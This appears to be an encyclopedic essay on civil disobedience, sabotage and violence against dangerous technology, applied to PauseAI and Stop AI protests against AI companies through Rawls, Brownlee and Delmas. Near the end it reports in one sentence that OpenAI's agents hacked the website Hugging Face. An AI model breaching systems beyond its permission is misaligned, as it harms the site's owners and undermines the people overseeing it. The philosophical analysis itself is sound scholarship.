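# Civil disobedience, uncivil disobedience and sabotage against dangerous technology

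## The kinds of protest and why lawbreaking needs a justification

Civil disobedience is deliberate, principled lawbreaking meant to change a law, a policy or a practice. Scholars usually credit the term to the American writer Henry David Thoreau. He refused for years to pay his state poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, and was jailed for it in 1846. His essay on the subject was published in 1849 as "Resistance to Civil Government" and retitled "Civil Disobedience" in 1866, after his death. Liberal philosophers in the United States developed most of the philosophical theory from the late 1950s to the 1970s, with the civil rights movement and the protests against the Vietnam War in mind.

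Protest against technology dates back at least to the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, says they objected to the unchecked introduction of machines that disrupted their lives, and turned to violence after nobody listened (quoted in Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Later campaigns have opposed nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and, since 2023, the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people in these campaigns believe that a technology may kill them or others. The philosophical question is what that belief permits them to do.

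### From lawful protest to violence

Lawful protest includes petitions, boycotts and authorised marches. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of technology firms including OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by one of the organising groups, describes the march as the largest protest until then to focus solely on the risks of AI.

Conscientious objection means refusing to take part in something for reasons of conscience, without necessarily trying to change it for others. The standard example is the pacifist conscript who refuses to serve. Many legal systems exempt him, so he may break no law. Civil disobedience does break the law, as suffragists did when they voted despite laws barring women from voting. The American philosopher John Rawls, whose definition is the best known, also requires it to be public, non-violent and done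 with a willingness to accept punishment.

Obstruction means physically preventing a lawful activity temporarily without destroying anything substantial, as when members of Stop AI chained shut the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2025. It can be a form of civil disobedience. Covert lawbreaking fits Rawls's definition less well. Someone who secretly takes animals out of a laboratory mainly wants to end their suffering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* observes, and any message to the public is secondary. The philosopher Candice Delmas groups covert acts with evasive, violent and deliberately offensive ones as "uncivil disobedience", a term that leaves open whether a given act is justified.

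Sabotage is damaging or disabling property to stop or delay the activity it serves. Four activists from the British group Palestine Action broke into a UK site of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems and smashed equipment, hoping to disrupt the production of weapons that they feared would kill people in Gaza. Melley (2026), in *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory*, put the damage at £1.2 million; the judge sentenced them to several years in prison. The raid also led to a clash that left a police officer with a broken back, so it harmed a person as well as property. Violence against persons is force or threats that injure people or are likely to. An example is the attempted firebombing in April 2026 of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly by a 20-year-old man.

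The sequence roughly follows how severely the law treats each kind of act, but it is a poor guide to how much harm each one does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may well have worse consequences than a minor act of vandalism. A lawful protest can also become illegal while it is under way, for example when the police declare an authorised march unlawful and order the crowd to leave.

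Raz's example shows that breaking the law and doing harm are separate things that a protester may have to justify. The ambulance crew must justify only the harm. A trespasser who sits for an hour in an empty lobby has little to justify besides the lawbreaking, while a saboteur must justify both.

### Breaking a law one does not oppose

When Rosa Parks kept her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, she broke the ordinance she objected to, which philosophers call direct disobedience. Anti-war protesters who staged sit-ins in government buildings practiced indirect disobedience, because they broke trespass law to protest against something else. The philosopher Carl Cohen preferred the direct kind because onlookers can see at once what the protest is about. Most writers accept both, since opponents of many injustices have no suitable law to break. For example, same-sex couples cannot protest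 by marrying illegally where the law does not let them marry.

Opponents of AI development are in much the same position. No law requires anyone to build advanced AI, so they can't protest by refusing to obey one. An engineer who objects to the work can usually resign without breaking the law. Someone who leaks a company's confidential files because he thinks the secrecy rules are wrong comes closest to direct disobedience, though the rule he breaks is about disclosure rather than building AI. Other opponents who want to protest by breaking the law have to break one they don't object to, usually by trespassing or ignoring an order to disperse.

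Only direct disobedience can bring the disputed law before a court as a test case. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that in June 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the OpenAI blockaders, of trespassing and other offences. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI may build what it is building. The indirect disobedient also lacks an argument that Parks had, which was that an unjust ordinance did not bind her. People who block doors seldom think trespass law unjust, and most would want its protection for their own homes, so their justification cannot rest on any injustice in the law they break.

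### The duty to obey the law

Most classic accounts of civil disobedience assume that citizens of a reasonably just democracy have a moral duty, called political obligation, to obey its laws, including laws they dislike. Philosophers have proposed many grounds for this duty, but none is widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007). Some philosophers think that no satisfactory ground exists.

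The argument from fair play holds that people who benefit from others' obedience but refuse the burden of obeying take a free ride. Socrates hints at it in Plato's *Crito* when he declines to escape from an Athenian prison. In George Klosko's modern version, a scheme of mutual protection forms around a man who finds its duties tiresome. Klosko concludes that the man must still do his share because safety is such an important good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* suggests that this conclusion may rest on a general duty to help provide essential goods rather than on fairness.

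Rawls relied on a duty of that sort. He thought that most citizens had never taken on an obligation to obey, but that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, which normally requires keeping their laws. A third ground is that citizens have an equal say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a democratic view of authority on which an elected assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making law. On this view, someone who breaks the law after losing the vote gives her own opinion more weight than her neighbour's.

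Fair play and the natural duty both count against a blockade of an AI company, since the blockaders drop a restraint that they rely on others to keep. Equal say counts for less than it first seems to, because no electorate voted to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all tasks. Companies chose to pursue it, and legislatures have mostly let them. A defender of the law can reply that leaving something legal is also a decision, which voters can reverse, and that trespass law has all the democratic backing it needs. That reply is fair on behalf of the people whom the blockade shuts out, but it is a less convincing reason to treat present AI policy as the majority's considered verdict.

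Hardly anyone now believes that the duty to obey the law is absolute, though Kant came close to saying so. To outweigh it, a protester must be responding to a grave wrong or danger. Her protest must also be a last resort, meaning that less harmful means have been tried or would clearly fail, and proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not too great for the harm it can be expected to prevent. Some prospect of success helps, although a delay that spares the victims for a while can count as success. David Lefkowitz builds the exception into the duty itself, arguing that it requires people either to obey the law or to disobey it civilly.

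Many recent writers doubt that there is any general duty to obey the law. Even if they are right, protest that interferes with other people still needs a justification. An employee locked out of her office by protesters would have a valid complaint against them even if the state had no authority over anyone.

### How dangerous technology differs from segregation

Racial segregation was the model case for the theory of civil disobedience. It was a wrong that anyone could see, the state enforced it by law, and the two sides disagreed about justice. Protest against AI development differs from that case in four ways.

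The harm lies in the future, and people dispute whether it will happen. A protester therefore has to consider how likely the disaster is and, as is easily forgotten, how much her own act would reduce that likelihood. Proportionality requires weighing the damage her act does against the harm it can be expected to prevent, which may be a tiny part of the harm feared. If she could weigh it against the whole of the feared harm, the prospect of human extinction would justify any act, even a useless one.

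The target is also a private company. Rawls wrote of changing laws and government policies, but later writers, including Michael Walzer, have extended the proper targets to private bodies such as banks, health insurers, laboratories and factory farms. A company's business plan has no democratic authority, so defying it does not insult fellow voters. But no single company can bring about a general ban, because its rivals would carry on. Kaufmyn seems to have reached the same conclusion. She told reporters outside San Francisco's City Hall that legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

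Training a powerful AI model is also legal. Civil rights lawyers could appeal to the Constitution against a city ordinance, but opponents of AI can point to no settled higher law that forbids such training, so they are asking for a new prohibition. The company's staff have every legal right to go in to work. Legality proves little about morality, since the slavery Thoreau protested was legal too, but it does make the protester's case harder to state in terms that a court will accept.

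The last difference may be the most important, because a protester may be right about justice but wrong about the facts. Segregationists and civil rights marchers disagreed about how to treat people, whereas OpenAI's staff and the protesters outside agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and disagree about whether the work risks it. Ronald Dworkin, a leading liberal legal philosopher, thought protest against nuclear weapons unjustifiable to the extent that it rested on a judgement of policy and not on fundamental principle. Robert Goodin replied that the distinction is flimsy and that disobedients should pursue the common good in matters such as international and climate policy.

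Goodin has the stronger argument about subject matter, because whether a policy will kill people is clearly a question of justice to those people. But Dworkin's worry is still partly right. A sit-in at a segregated lunch counter could make a majority look at what it was doing, whereas one outside an AI company cannot show that a future machine will escape control. Protesters' willingness to go to jail is good evidence that they sincerely believe it will, but sincere beliefs are often mistaken.

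### The disagreement about AI risk

The central fear is that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that humanity will not survive. Stop AI's published proposal adds mass job loss and other harms. Some scientists share the central fear. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn's defence. In August 2026 NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* reported that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI laboratories had signed a letter warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. People can share the concern without endorsing the blockade, as International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* notes.

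Other specialists are unpersuaded. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("the first in the world"), an Israeli news report from the same month, describes the extreme scenarios as far from a scientific consensus. It says AI researchers disagree about how soon superhuman AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, though universities, governments and the companies themselves now study the risk seriously. The laboratory researchers' letter, a warning from a thousand insiders, makes the fear hard to dismiss as fantasy, but a list of signatures gives no probability and leaves out the colleagues who declined to sign. A protester can reasonably say that the danger is a real possibility, but not that it is known.

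### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and it keeps to lawful protest. Under its code of conduct, participants promise to remain non-violent and to take responsibility for complying with all applicable laws. PauseAI gives a practical reason for non-violence in the code, which is that violence is the quickest way to undermine the group's message.

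Stop AI began in 2024 and wants a permanent ban. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both left PauseAI over tactics. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports PauseAI's account that its leadership would not let them take illegal direct action. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Stop AI favours non-violent lawbreaking. Its website, quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), cites non-violent movements that reached their goals quickly once enough people joined. Stop AI and PauseAI share much the same fear of extinction but disagree about whether to break the law over it, which suggests that the size of the danger does not settle the question even for people convinced of it.

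Both groups condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that the suspect had never been a member, though he had posted on both groups' online forums. Before the attack, in November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He then disappeared. Stop AI says that it removed both founders that year and that its present leaders are committed to non-violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. But Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, saw the attack as a reason for non-violent organising, which she said gives people "something other than violence to do".

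## Rawls's account of civil disobedience and protest against AI

Rawls tried to work out when citizens who accept their constitution may break the law to oppose something the majority has decided or allowed. Their natural duty to comply with the law can conflict with their right to defend their liberties and their duty to oppose injustice. He discussed this in sections 55 to 59 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which also circulate separately as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. PauseAI and Stop AI fell out over the same question.

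Rawls meant his theory only for a "nearly just" society. Simmons (2010), in *Disobedience and Its Objects*, describes such a society as a constitutional democracy whose basic institutions mostly follow the correct principles of justice but that still contains some serious injustices. In a thoroughly corrupt state, the conflict of duties does not arise. Rawls saw no difficulty in justifying non-violent opposition there, and he thought militant resistance was sometimes justified too.

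### The definition

Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent, conscientious and political act that breaks the law, usually to change the law or government policy. The people who do it address the majority's sense of justice and declare that, in their considered opinion, society is not respecting the terms on which free and equal people cooperate. Rawls compared the act to public speech, and the parts of the definition follow from that comparison.

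For Rawls, civil disobedience is political because an appeal to the whole community needs reasons that the whole community can recognise. Disobedients therefore invoke the principles of justice behind the constitution. They may also act from religious belief, as Martin Luther King Jr. did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later counted King's activism as civil disobedience because King could also have given public reasons for it. Disobedients can't justify their actions by self-interest alone. Opponents of AI development easily meet this condition, since the danger they describe threatens everyone.

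Rawls required civil disobedients to act openly and give fair notice, because speech needs an audience. Critics object that giving notice can prevent the protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if anti-nuclear activists announce that they will trespass on a military base, the authorities will stop them.

Rawls thought that injuring people is incompatible with addressing them. He wrote that civil disobedience may "warn and admonish", but "it is not itself a threat", and he thought that any interference with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message. He also distinguished civil disobedience from obstruction, and that distinction makes many AI protests hard to classify. On 19 November 2026, when shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the doors of its San Francisco headquarters. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall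 Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations. A sit-down that everyone expects the police to clear within hours is mostly a statement. But Guido Reichstadter, one of the four according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), said that collective action could "end this development", which sounds more like a plan to stop the work than an appeal to voters.

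A protest that breaks no law can be further from Rawls's model than an illegal one. Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building later that month. He said it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for 40 days or more to pressure the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. He also appealed to the public by urging Californians to ask their governor for a legislative session on self-improving AI.

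Rawls says that people find it hard to prove to others that they are acting conscientiously, and hard to be sure of it themselves. Acting openly and accepting the legal consequences is a pledge of sincerity. It also expresses fidelity to law, meaning respect for the legal system as a whole. Someone can accept a penalty without agreeing that she deserves it, and Rawls's definition allows her to contest the charge in court. Standing trial for blockading OpenAI therefore did not make Kaufmyn's protest less civil.

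The act must also be contrary to law, at least in the disobedient's own view. Someone who only wants a court to test a statute would give way if the court upheld it, but a civil disobedient would keep opposing it. She is asking her audience for a change in law or policy. A pacifist who refuses to serve in the army may not expect to persuade anyone, which is one reason Rawls calls his act conscientious refusal rather than civil disobedience.

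### The conditions of justification

An act can fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience and still be wrong. Rawls gave several conditions for justified civil disobedience but called them presumptions, which means other considerations may override them. He thought precise principles for deciding actual cases were out of the question.

Rawls requires the protest to target a substantial and clear injustice. His theory of justice has two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the right to vote, to own property and to move about freely. The second allows social and economic inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity and only if they benefit the worst off (the difference principle). He would mostly confine civil disobedience to serious violations of equal liberty and blatant violations of fair opportunity. When a state denies a minority the vote, the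 wrong may be "obvious to all" without any study of the effects of institutions. Judgements about whether an economic policy is unfair to the poorest depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", statistics and hunches. Self-interest and prejudice easily distort such judgements, so he would normally leave a dispute about tax law to ordinary politics.

Rawls also requires that protesters have already made normal appeals to the majority in good faith, without success. They need not have exhausted every legal means, since further appeals are always possible, but past appeals must have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". He made an exception for extreme cases. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, members of that minority could not be expected to petition first.

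A third condition applies when several groups have equally good claims. If they all broke the law at once, the disorder might damage the constitution that they all have a duty to support, so Rawls thought they should reach a political understanding that limits the total amount of disobedience. Protesters must also take into account possible injury to innocent third parties. Someone who meets all these conditions has a right to disobey but may still be unwise to use it, for instance if the protest would only provoke harsh retaliation or the public would not understand it.

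### Whether imposing a disputed risk is a clear injustice

Opponents of AI often complain that nobody asked them. Activists from Pull The Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, interrupted a technology industry dinner in London with shouts of "We did not consent", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The serious argument behind the slogan is that exposing someone to a substantial chance of death without her agreement wrongs her even if she survives. A man who points a partly loaded revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs her even if the chamber is empty. On this argument, protesters have to show that the risk is substantial and that the people exposed to it never authorised it, but not that AI will kill people.

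The AI companies have partly conceded that there is a risk. Pho reports that Anthropic, in the documents for its share sale, told investors that advanced AI might act independently and, if not properly restrained, could cause a catastrophe or even threaten human survival. Anthropic's shareholders will collect most of the profit, but people who own no shares will also bear the risk.

Two passages in Rawls strengthen the argument. He held that a state may conscript its citizens only to defend liberty itself, and must then spread the hazards of war as evenly as it can. He assumed that those hazards came from an unjust attack from outside. The hazards of AI come from firms that chose to create them, so his justification for imposing danger does not apply, unless a hostile country would otherwise build the same systems first. The other passage explains why he was content to leave economic injustices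 to ordinary politics. He presumed that where equal liberty is secure, other injustices "will not get out of hand". This reasoning does not cover extinction, because voters could not reverse it the way they can repeal an unfair tax at the next election.

The opposing case starts with everyday risks. Drivers, airlines and chemical plants all expose strangers to some chance of death without asking each of them, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid much of ordinary life. A risk is unjust when it is too large for its benefits or when its burdens fall unfairly. Judging whether the risk from AI is unjust requires estimating the likelihood of disaster, the value of what AI might contribute to medicine or income, and the chance that a rival would go ahead anyway. Rawls wanted to keep such speculative beliefs out of civil disobedience. The revolver example is persuasive because everyone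 agrees about the odds, whereas people disagree about the odds of an AI disaster. Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence than it seems, since a company selling shares has a legal incentive to disclose even remote dangers. The risk also does not mark anyone as a second-class citizen, as segregation did, because extinction would kill the engineers and shareholders too.

Dworkin's distinction between principle and policy does not settle the dispute. The protesters' difficulty is showing that the risk is large enough to be unjust. The case for a ban on AI development does not meet Rawls's standard of an injustice obvious to all, because it depends on a forecast that informed people dispute.

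One part of the complaint does not depend on a forecast. Companies that say their products could endanger humanity are deciding for everyone how much danger to accept, and no comprehensive federal law constrains that decision. A critic can answer that citizens remain free to vote for such a law, so nobody has lost an equal liberty. This is a good answer if Rawls's list of wrongs settles when civil disobedience is justified, but he offered the list as a presumption, and the reason for overriding it is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. Even then, this part of the complaint supports a demand for public control over the risk, such as audits with legal force, while Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban still depends on the forecast.

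Rawls also held that a country whose right to wage war is doubtful must accept tighter limits on how it fights. If the same applies to protest, uncertainty about AI is no reason not to protest, but it counts against methods that burden other people.

### Whether lawful appeals had failed by late 2026

Opponents of unregulated AI development had made many normal appeals by the end of 2026. They had marched and lobbied, and in July more than 1,000 researchers at the leading laboratories had signed their letter of warning.

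The federal executive gave them little. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a committee without dissent but failed after the letter.

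On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that the one-page accord calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee, but creates no enforceable federal requirements. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Critics had asked for such measures, but a company that missed the deadlines would not be breaking the law.

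Companies also paused some of their own work during 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, though Anthropic kept developing more advanced systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The pauses suggest that warnings had some effect inside the companies, but they give the public no control, since a company can end its own pause at any time.

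Legislators and voters responded more than the White House did. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 law with one that a privacy group considers much weaker. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed bill, unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

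The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll combined the two subjects, some of those voters may have cared more about a data centre near their home than about extinction. Still, more than two dozen House members from both parties soon formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the leading House bill so that it would not override stronger state laws and would subject developers to audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

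This record supports the claim that appeals to the president had failed, but not that the majority was immovable or apathetic, as Rawls's condition requires. The claim about the majority was most plausible in the weeks after the accord, and the election weakened it. Sixteen days after the vote, protesters at Stop AI's sit-in at Anthropic's doors told KTVU that they hoped the new Congress would find bipartisan support for regulation. 80,000 Hours (2026), which gives career advice and promotes work on AI safety, had already published a plan for how that Congress could prevent an AI disaster. The courts were open too, and four non-profit groups had sued in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or releasing new models.

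A protester can reply that a channel which works too late has also failed. The new majorities, 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a binding federal law might have to wait for another president. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, telling the panel Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If superintelligence is that close, the wait could be fatal. Rawls illustrated his exception for extreme cases with a persecution that anyone could recognise, whereas the urgency of AI depends on the same disputed forecast, so the exception helps only those who already accept that forecast. The condition would come closer to being met if Congress ignored the issue or the president vetoed what it passed.

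### Competing claims and prudence

Rawls's call for restraint among groups with equal claims hardly limits AI protest at its present size. Police arrested five people at Anthropic's Manhattan offices on 9 November and four in San Francisco ten days later, far too little lawbreaking to threaten a constitution. His other worry, that a crowded public forum distorts each group's message, is more relevant. Tom's Guide reports that the Manhattan protesters came from climate and community groups and feared that the AI boom would end in an economic crash. Stop AI's concern in San Francisco was extinction, which someone who saw both protests on the news could easily have missed.

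Rawls also advised each group to presume that other groups' claims are as strong as its own. A Stop AI member who claims a right to block doors must therefore be ready to grant the same right to people whose cause she thinks mistaken, such as anti-abortion protesters who trespass at clinics. They too believe they are saving lives. If she objects that their beliefs are wrong, she has to explain why her own disputed belief should count for more.

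The recent growth of lawful groups is a prudential reason for caution about breaking the law. Formosa Deportiva reports that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the website Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Alarming news brought in these volunteers without a blockade, although the figures don't show how many people a blockade might have attracted or put off.

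Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the problem and how open they are to drastic measures. On Rawls's account, advocates can hold both positions consistently, and the gap need not reflect hypocrisy or timidity, because a person can believe there is an emergency and still think that the majority has not yet refused to listen.

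### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that the definition is too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say it requires such good behaviour that most acts that qualify as civil disobedience are bound to look justifiable. It also excludes acts that many people admire, such as Edward Snowden's leak of secret files on US surveillance. Snowden copied the files covertly, but some philosophers count the leak as civil disobedience because he later took responsibility for it. Delmas goes further and argues that uncivil acts can also be justified.

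Rawls anticipated part of this objection. In a note he says he does not mean that only his restricted form of dissent is ever justified in a democracy. This reply defends the definition but limits its use. An engineer who secretly leaks a laboratory's files can conclude from the definition that her act is not civil disobedience, but Rawls's theory contains no conditions for judging whether the leak is right.

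Another objection is that successful movements did more than appeal to conscience. King wrote of the need for "constructive coercive power". Rawls's defenders can reply that his idea of a sense of justice was unusually modest. He thought it was more likely to show when a majority "cannot bring itself" to use all its force against a minority. He did not expect noble declarations or great sacrifices. Pressure can work through conscience by making people see what it would take to suppress the protest. This fits civil rights marches that met police violence better than it fits protests at an AI company, where police hand out a few citations.

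Rawls's assumption that society is nearly just draws the most fundamental criticism. The philosopher David Lyons argued that under slavery, racial segregation in the American South and British rule in India, there was no moral presumption in favour of obeying the law, so resisters did not need to justify breaking it. Rawls could largely agree, since he excluded corrupt regimes from his theory. They disagree over which societies the theory covers, and the America of the civil rights movement is a doubtful case.

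Americans who oppose AI development have less reason to put themselves outside Rawls's account. They can vote, organise and sue, and the 2026 election showed that their votes can change who controls Congress. They may fairly say that industry has too much influence over the government. Lau and colleagues report that Trump personally lobbied the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive in November. But Rawls never required politics to be free of such influence, and voters had just given the opposition the power to investigate it.

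Rawls's account is harder to apply to people outside the United States, because he restricted his discussion of civil disobedience to injustices within a single society. The Pull The Plug activists in London believe that American companies may kill them, but they can't vote in American elections. They can appeal to the British majority, and Britain can regulate what happens on its territory or press for a treaty, but it can't pass a law that stops a laboratory in San Francisco. When a danger crosses borders, Rawls's account leaves most of the people exposed to it without a majority that could grant what they ask.

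## Brownlee on conviction, disobedience and refusing to take part

Rawls judged a protest largely by the injustice it opposes, while Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, starts by asking what it takes for a protester to hold a moral belief sincerely. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), she argues that people who break the law openly often show more sincerity than people who quietly refuse to take part in what they think is wrong. The comparison matters for AI because some people who fear the technology also build it, and they can refuse a project or resign without joining a protest.

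### Conviction and conscience

Brownlee distinguishes conviction from conscience, two words that people often use interchangeably. A conviction is a serious and sincere moral commitment. It may be mistaken, and a zealot can have strong convictions with very little conscience. Law and Religion Forum's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) summarises her view of conscience as "genuine moral responsiveness". Delmas (2015), in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, explains it as a set of practical skills, rooted in self-knowledge, that help a person see which values should come first in her situation.

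Brownlee's communicative principle of conscientiousness sets four conditions for a sincere conviction. Suppose an engineer believes that training ever more powerful AI is wrong. Consistency requires her to avoid such work as far as she can. Universality requires her to judge the same work wrong when her colleagues do it, unless she can say what makes their case different. Non-evasion requires her to accept the risks of living by her belief, such as losing her job. Dialogue requires her to be willing to explain her reasons to people who disagree.

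The first two conditions are familiar in moral philosophy, but the other two are controversial. Brownlee derives them from the first two in her *Reply to Critics*. Consistency rules out evasion because someone who drops a commitment whenever it becomes burdensome is inconsistent. Universality calls for dialogue because someone who thinks that other people are acting wrongly but never tells them so has a judgement with "no practical force behind it".

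### Why Brownlee ranks open protest above private refusal

Liberal states usually treat private objectors more leniently than public protesters. Germany's constitution forbids the state to make anyone bear arms against his conscience, and many countries let health workers decline to provide abortions. Delmas counted 48 US states that let parents refuse vaccination for their children on religious grounds. Protesters rarely get such exemptions, and American judges generally stop juries from hearing evidence that a protest was necessary. The usual explanation is that a private objector wants only to avoid taking part in what he believes is wrong, whereas a protester chooses her offence for its effect on an audience.

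Brownlee's argument for the opposite ranking has five steps:

1. People are capable of deep moral commitments, and a society that respects them as persons should give them some room to live by those commitments.
2. A commitment counts as a sincere conviction only if it meets the conditions of consistency, universality, non-evasion and dialogue.
3. Someone who breaks the law openly and with restraint, in order to condemn a law or policy, accepts the risks of her belief and offers other people her reasons.
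4. Someone who disobeys in secret and hopes that nobody will notice does neither.
5. The open protester therefore shows her conviction better and has the stronger claim to protection.

Brownlee also renames conscientious objection "personal disobedience", to avoid suggesting that the private objector is more conscientious than the civil disobedient. But many objectors are not secretive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a conscript who openly refuses to serve, and is charged for it, with one who dodges the draft. Only the draft dodger fits the fourth step of her argument. The argument therefore gives a reason to rank openness above evasion, but not to rank protest above refusal in general.

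### Can a silent person be sincere?

The moral philosopher Thomas Hill tested the conditions on Thomas More, who was executed for refusing to accept Henry VIII as head of the English Church. Hill imagined a luckier More who hides his opinion, keeps his family safe and dies in bed. Surely this More could still sincerely believe that the king was wrong.

Brownlee answers in her *Reply to Critics* that the luckier More is more committed to his family than to his belief about the Church. She is more lenient with a More who lives on an island with nobody to talk to. He can count as sincere if he would have defended his belief and accepted the consequences, given the chance.

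Delmas thinks the conditions are still too narrow, because Soviet dissidents who kept quiet to stay out of the camps had convictions too. Brownlee's book allows people to stay silent when speaking would burden them too much, but Delmas replies that this exception defeats the purpose of the conditions, which was to make sincerity visible. If a person can meet them without saying anything, observers again have to guess whether she is sincere.

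I think Delmas is right that silence is weak evidence of insincerity when speaking out is risky, and this matters for judging AI workers. Openness is still good evidence of sincerity, as Rawls also thought. Delmas suggests keeping Brownlee's preference for open disobedience but basing it on communication itself. On this view, the public protester deserves protection because she gives other people something to consider and answer, and nobody needs to decide whether she is more sincere than the private objector.

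### True belief, fanatics and the burden on others

Brownlee does not claim that sincerity makes a belief true. She thinks conscience, which is more demanding than conviction, should guide action. But a person cannot easily tell which of the two she is following because, as Delmas observes, conviction feels like conscience from the inside. Delmas also observes that people who benefit from an injustice are especially likely to miss it. An AI engineer with valuable shares therefore has reason to distrust her confidence that the work is safe. A protester whose friends all expect extinction should also ask whether she would notice evidence against it.

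William Smith, a political theorist, objects that restraint may be only a tactic to win sympathy. Brownlee accepts in her *Reply to Critics* that nobody can read minds, and suggests looking at conduct over time, such as how long the person has worked for the cause and how much she gains from it. Smith also doubts that civil disobedients need to be open to changing their minds, since Rosa Parks did not have to consider that segregation might be right. Brownlee replies that Parks would still have tried to understand her opponents' fears and upbringing. This reply makes dialogue easier to combine with firm belief, but it requires less of the protester than Brownlee's talk of people knowing they may be mistaken.

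That demand for humility suits protest against AI better than protest against segregation, because an opponent of AI development relies on a forecast that new evidence could change. She should be able to say what would make her less worried. A protester who treats every safety advance as a trick and every accident as proof that she is right may be sincere, but she isn't taking part in a dialogue.

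Fanatics may pass Brownlee's test for conviction more easily than she would like. The test requires convictions to be coherent and minimally responsive to evidence. She thinks activists who kill abortion providers usually fail it because they show contempt for one life while demanding respect for another. Delmas answers that such a killer could claim to be defending innocent third parties, and Brownlee concedes that this claim would make his position consistent. Delmas gives a simpler reason to deny him protection, which is that he harms people without their consent. The same reason applies to anyone who attacks an AI executive, sincerely believing that it will save humanity.

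Private refusal also often burdens other people less than protest does. A pacifist who refuses to serve in the army inconveniences few people, whereas a blockade can keep hundreds from their work. But the difference depends on the case. A parent who refuses vaccination exposes his own child to disease and, if enough parents do the same, other people's children too. A pharmacist who refuses to dispense emergency contraception burdens the customer little if she can go elsewhere, but a great deal if he keeps her prescription. The burden on others is a separate matter from sincerity, so even a clearly sincere protester has to justify that burden.

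### A moral right to disobey

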